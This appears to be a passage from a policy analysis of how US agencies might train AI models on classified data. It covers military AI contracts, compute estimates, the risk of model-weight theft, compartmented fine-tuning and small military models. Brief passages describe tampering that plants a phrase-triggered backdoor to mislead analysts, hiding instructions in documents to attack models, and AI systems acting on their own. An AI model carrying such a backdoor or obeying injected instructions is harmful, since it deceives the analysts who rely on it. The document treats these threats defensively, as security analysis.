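Later announcements are consistent with the plan but do not show that anyone has carried it out. The Pentagon's May agreements with AI companies cover deploying models on classified networks. Its proposed AI Arsenal and the classified cloud that CoreWeave and Leidos hope to offer would both include training, but no finished site has been announced for either. NSPM-11 gave agencies until early October to start exchanging AI data and models across their separate networks. If one agency fine-tuned a model on its reports, others might then be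 able to use it.

The military's contracts show that it wanted customized models, but a model can be customized without being trained on classified information. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. In July 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI each agreed to build military prototypes for up to $200 million. These became the basis for AI tools now running on classified networks.

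*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in one of the documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates." OpenAI says it rejected that clause and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Either way, OpenAI could train a model to refuse less often without classified data or a high-security facility.

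The version of ChatGPT added to the military's unclassified platform in August keeps users' data inside its environment and does not train on it, Fortune (2026) reports. In Vincent's September coverage of the Pentagon's move away from Anthropic, officials discussed which models ran on classified systems and how well users liked them, but did not discuss training on classified data. No agency or company had publicly confirmed such training by early December 2026, although an agency that had begun might well keep it secret.

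### Training scale and classified capacity

Whether the government could pretrain a frontier model depends largely on how many accelerators it can use for one training run. Agencies do not publish the size of their classified AI clusters, but figures are public for El Capitan, a classified supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore that simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,500 accelerators and draws about 30 megawatts.

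Commercial sites are much larger. Meta said in 2025 that it would bring a one-gigawatt site in Ohio online in 2026, and OpenAI and its partners planned about 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas. Guo and Tomlinson write that new AI data centers can dwarf the most powerful traditional supercomputers.

Pretraining the largest Llama 3.1 model took roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). The table shows estimates of how long different facilities would need to repeat that 2024 run, or to complete one 50 times larger. The factor of 50 is an assumption, because developers seldom publish the size of their current runs. The estimates use the same efficiency as before, with El Capitan's older chips running at about 40 percent of the speed of the others, and assume that the whole facility works on one job without breaking down.

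| Facility | Power | Accelerators | Repeating the Llama 3.1 run | A run 50 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Secret hall in the earlier example | 12 megawatts | 7,200 | 59 days | 8 years |
| El Capitan | 30 megawatts | 44,500 | 24 days | 3.3 years |
| Planned AI Arsenal national center | 100 megawatts | 60,000 | 7 days | About a year |
| Large commercial campus | 1 gigawatt | 600,000 | 17 hours | 35 days |

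The government could therefore pretrain a capable model. One national center could repeat the 2024 run in a week. The larger run would take it a year, compared with five weeks at a commercial campus, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. During that year, the center couldn't use those accelerators to answer analysts' questions.

The planned projects would offer less capacity for a single training run than their combined size implies, because that capacity will be split up. Amazon will divide its government expansion among several regions and classification levels. The Pentagon could complete the larger run in about a month and a half if it put the roughly 770 megawatts that its AI Arsenal request might buy in one place, but it plans to spread the money over several sites of different sizes.

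A national center would be far more useful for post-training. Weeks of reinforcement learning on classified tasks, such as matching intercepted messages with satellite images, could occupy tens of thousands of accelerators. This may be what the Pentagon means when it says the AI Arsenal is for training, though it has not published such details.

### The argument from the least protected copy

One argument for securing training is that an agency's facility protects only the copy of the model inside it. A company that trains a model and delivers it to an agency normally keeps its own copy of the weights, because it sells the model to other customers and builds new versions from it.

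A single stolen copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because nothing is missing. RAND warned in a 2024 report that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them." The owner can't switch off the stolen model or make it refuse requests, because the thief runs it on separate machines and can retrain it.

A thief has most reason to target the copy of a model's weights that is easiest to steal, which at present is probably the developer's. Outside estimates put leading developers at about SL3, well below the level that would stop a determined state. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, although she expected companies to increasingly confine weights to data centers.

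Some invented numbers show how little the government can then achieve alone. Suppose a foreign service has a 30 percent chance of stealing a model from the developer and a 10 percent chance of stealing the government's copy, and the two attempts are independent. Its chance of getting the model is

1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 37 percent.

If the government cuts the risk at its facility to 1 percent, the total falls to 30.7 percent. If the developer instead cuts its own risk to 10 percent and the government does nothing, the total falls to 19 percent. The attempts may not be independent, for example because both sites use the same chips, but the total can never be lower than the risk at the weaker site.

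The government's copy of a model could also be easier to steal than the developer's. A developer might keep its best model inside an SL5 network and give one copy to an agency that runs it in an ordinary SCIF. A foreign intelligence service would then have good reason to attack the SCIF. This is a reason to build the kind of facility RAND describes, at least for models whose developers protect them well.

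Tampering before delivery is harder to contain than theft. Stealing the developer's copy of the model exposes none of the agency's secrets, but altering that copy before delivery puts a corrupted model in the agency's most secure room. The developer's signature would not reveal the change, and data diodes and slow outbound links would not stop the model from misleading analysts. The agency's tests might catch a flaw that appears often but could easily miss one triggered only by a particular phrase in a document.

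### What the argument leaves out

The argument is sound, but it only addresses keeping the model from an adversary. The plan's stated reason for high-security data centers is to protect the government's sensitive data. Analysts' questions, their documents and the model's answers exist only where the analysts use the model, and they need protection even if every foreign intelligence service already has the weights. A facility that only ran models would serve that purpose.

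A version trained on secrets may also exist only inside the government's facility. Someone who stole the model from the developer would then get the original, without the secret information. The theft could still do the agency some harm, because the thief could use the original to practice attacks, such as hiding instructions in documents. Attacks that work on one version of a model often work on closely related versions.

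The argument also doesn't require the government to do the training. If the problem is the developer's weak security, the government can help the developer improve it. The partnerships with AI companies that NSPM-11 calls for can include better physical and cyber security for data centers and research on defenses "that the private sector cannot undertake alone," in the White House's words. The partnerships are voluntary, so a company can turn down measures it finds too slow or expensive.

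### The case for government use only

Cost is the strongest practical reason for leaving pretraining to companies. At Amazon's price of about $38 billion per gigawatt, one commercial-scale campus would cost more than the Pentagon's whole request for the AI Arsenal. The government would also have to replace the accelerators every few years and pay for many experiments that never produce a usable model.

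An agency that trained its own model would also be relying on that model to keep up with the frontier. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said it had been a mistake for the department to rely on one model, because "every month this industry changes." He asked what would have happened if that model had fallen behind the frontier, Vincent reports. If a model falls behind, an agency that buys models can switch suppliers, but one that has spent a year training its own has a strong incentive to keep using it.

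Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the government is a major buyer of AI systems it could neither build itself nor easily give up. That is a fairly accurate description, and it could also be an argument for developing some ability to train models, since a customer that can't replicate a product has little leverage over its supplier. Even a model somewhat behind the frontier would give the government some leverage.

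Clearances are another obstacle, because many leading researchers are foreign citizens. The March plan largely avoids this by keeping company employees away from the classified data. That is feasible for fine-tuning with a method the company has already tested. It would be much harder for training a new frontier model, because researchers have to diagnose problems during the training run.

The need for outside data is only a modest obstacle to training in a sealed facility. Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 60 terabytes, which fits on a few drives. A one-gigabit-per-second data diode could transfer them in less than six days. Images and video would take longer. Checking the data for deliberately planted harmful material is harder than moving it, but a company training in an ordinary building has the same problem. Training also increasingly involves tasks in which a model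 searches the web or uses live software, so a sealed facility would need copies of those services.

Classified work would also slow research. Staff would need approval for new software and could not freely discuss results with outside colleagues. If a team usually tests one new idea a day and security reviews stretch each test to three days, it will test about 120 ideas a year instead of 365. AI developers compete partly on how quickly they test ideas, so if only one lab accepted these delays, it would probably fall behind.

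The SL5 Task Force expects this trade-off to change. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. At that stage, a company might earn more from the research its models do internally than from selling access to them, and it would lose fewer customers by isolating them. An automated researcher inside the network wouldn't need a visa or a clearance. But a lab whose models did a month's research in a day would lose more from each day's delay, so it might be even less willing to wait for reviews.

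### A private facility built to the same standard

A company could avoid several of these problems by building a training site to the government's security standard without bringing any classified information into it. Its staff would not need clearances, and no intelligence agency would have to accredit the rooms. The company would pay for the site and could use it for commercial models. Agencies would buy a finished model from a developer that was hard to steal from or sabotage.

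The SL5 draft proposes borrowing the SCIF rules but applying only some of them, depending on the threat. A company worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys could apply different rules from one that also fears sabotage, an AI system acting on its own, or the theft of its methods. A training site would need to consider all of these threats. It contains the code and experimental results that show how to make the next model, and RAND identifies 44 ways an attacker could steal such insights.

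Reviews of such a site would still be slow and construction would still be expensive, and no law requires anyone to build one. A company would also have trouble proving that it had met the standard. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most common security standards were not designed for AI training, so developers are left to treat a training site as an ordinary data center or improvise their own controls. The SL5 draft is meant to fill that gap, but it is incomplete, and companies would certify themselves.

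For frontier pretraining, securing the developer's own facilities is a better option than building a government-run site. It fixes the developer's weak security directly and keeps the people who know how to do the work. The government would have to pay part of the cost or make security a condition of its contracts, because the added security protects the country as well as the company's product.

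### A model fine-tuned on intelligence reports

An intelligence agency that fine-tunes a commercial model on reports from ten compartments has to do so in an accredited facility, and one rack might be enough. It can't use RAND's sealed design for the training, but it could train the model in a separate room and send the finished weights to a sealed facility by courier.

The main difficulty with training a model on data from ten compartments is deciding who may use it. The model might repeat a passage from any compartment, and nobody can reliably prevent that, so every user would need approval for all ten. Covering every combination of compartments with a separate model would require 1,023 models. The agency could instead train a small add-on for each compartment and load only those an analyst may use, but it would have to test how well the add-ons worked together.

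Fortune (2026) describes the same worry that training could expose information to the wrong people. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of a company that helps the government use AI securely, told the magazine that this was probably a $2 billion market. The problem is real, though Chaillan benefits if agencies agree that it is.

In many cases the agency would do better to keep the reports in a database than to train on them, and let the model look up only those the analyst is allowed to read. It could then correct or remove a report immediately, whereas removing one from a model's weights may require retraining from an earlier copy. Fine-tuning makes more sense for teaching a skill the model can't learn from a few documents, such as reading an unusual code or recognizing a type of radar signal.

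The argument about the least protected copy is weaker here because the reports never go to the developer, so better security there wouldn't protect them. It would protect the original model from theft and tampering before the agency receives it. According to the March reporting, the Defense Department keeps the data, but that doesn't settle who owns the new weights. If the company owns them, it could make another copy in its own building, so a contract should specify that it can't take them there.

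### A commercial model trained in a compliant building

Suppose a developer pretrains a frontier model in a building that meets a finished SL5 standard. The building contains no government secrets, and the model stays inside for six months while the developer tests it and uses it for research. During that time, a thief has no easier copy to steal.

Then the company releases the model to paying customers. To serve them quickly, it puts copies in commercial clouds in several countries, and attackers target the least protected cloud. Strong security at the training site has protected the weights for only six months, though that could be valuable if the model had dangerous abilities and others needed time to prepare.

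Protection against sabotage lasts longer than protection against theft. If nobody tampered with the model during training, the developer can sign the weights before they leave the training facility, and an agency can check that its copy is the same. A theft from a commercial cloud would not change the agency's copy. Preventing tampering is therefore a stronger reason to secure training than preventing theft, at least for a model the company will sell widely.

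An agency that bought such a model would still need its own accredited facility to use it on secret questions, and could also fine-tune it there. That classified facility would not replace the compliant site where the model was trained.

### A small military model trained from scratch

Suppose a navy laboratory trains a model with three billion weights to recognize ships and submarines from sonar and radar recordings. Training it on one trillion tokens of the government's own data takes 1.8 × 10²² calculations, which one rack could do in about three days. The objections about cost and scale don't apply to a model this small, and cleared government staff could train it without a frontier developer's help.

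Collecting the data may take longer than training the model. In Nextgov's *For DOD, the future of large language models is smaller* (2025), an employee of the data company Scale AI says that if a military commander rerouted an aircraft, nobody was collecting the reason because it was in a chat system. People who understand the work would have to find and label such information before a model could learn from it.

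A small model would not match the best commercial ones on general reasoning, but it could run in places they can't. An interviewee in Washington Technology's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* (2026) argues that a model "85% as capable" that works on a poor battlefield network is better than GPT-5 in a data center troops can't reach. The interviewee adds that defense startups "aren't trying to out-train OpenAI" but are adapting open models for classified use.

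No developer has a copy of the navy's model, so the government controls every copy. But copies on ships, drones and trucks are likely to be less secure than the one in the data center, and an enemy might capture one. The model is also small enough to be sent out over a slow outbound connection in hours. The laboratory would have to protect the weights on the equipment itself, for example with chips that erase their keys when someone opens them. It should also assume that an enemy will eventually get a copy, and leave out of the model any secret that would still matter by then.
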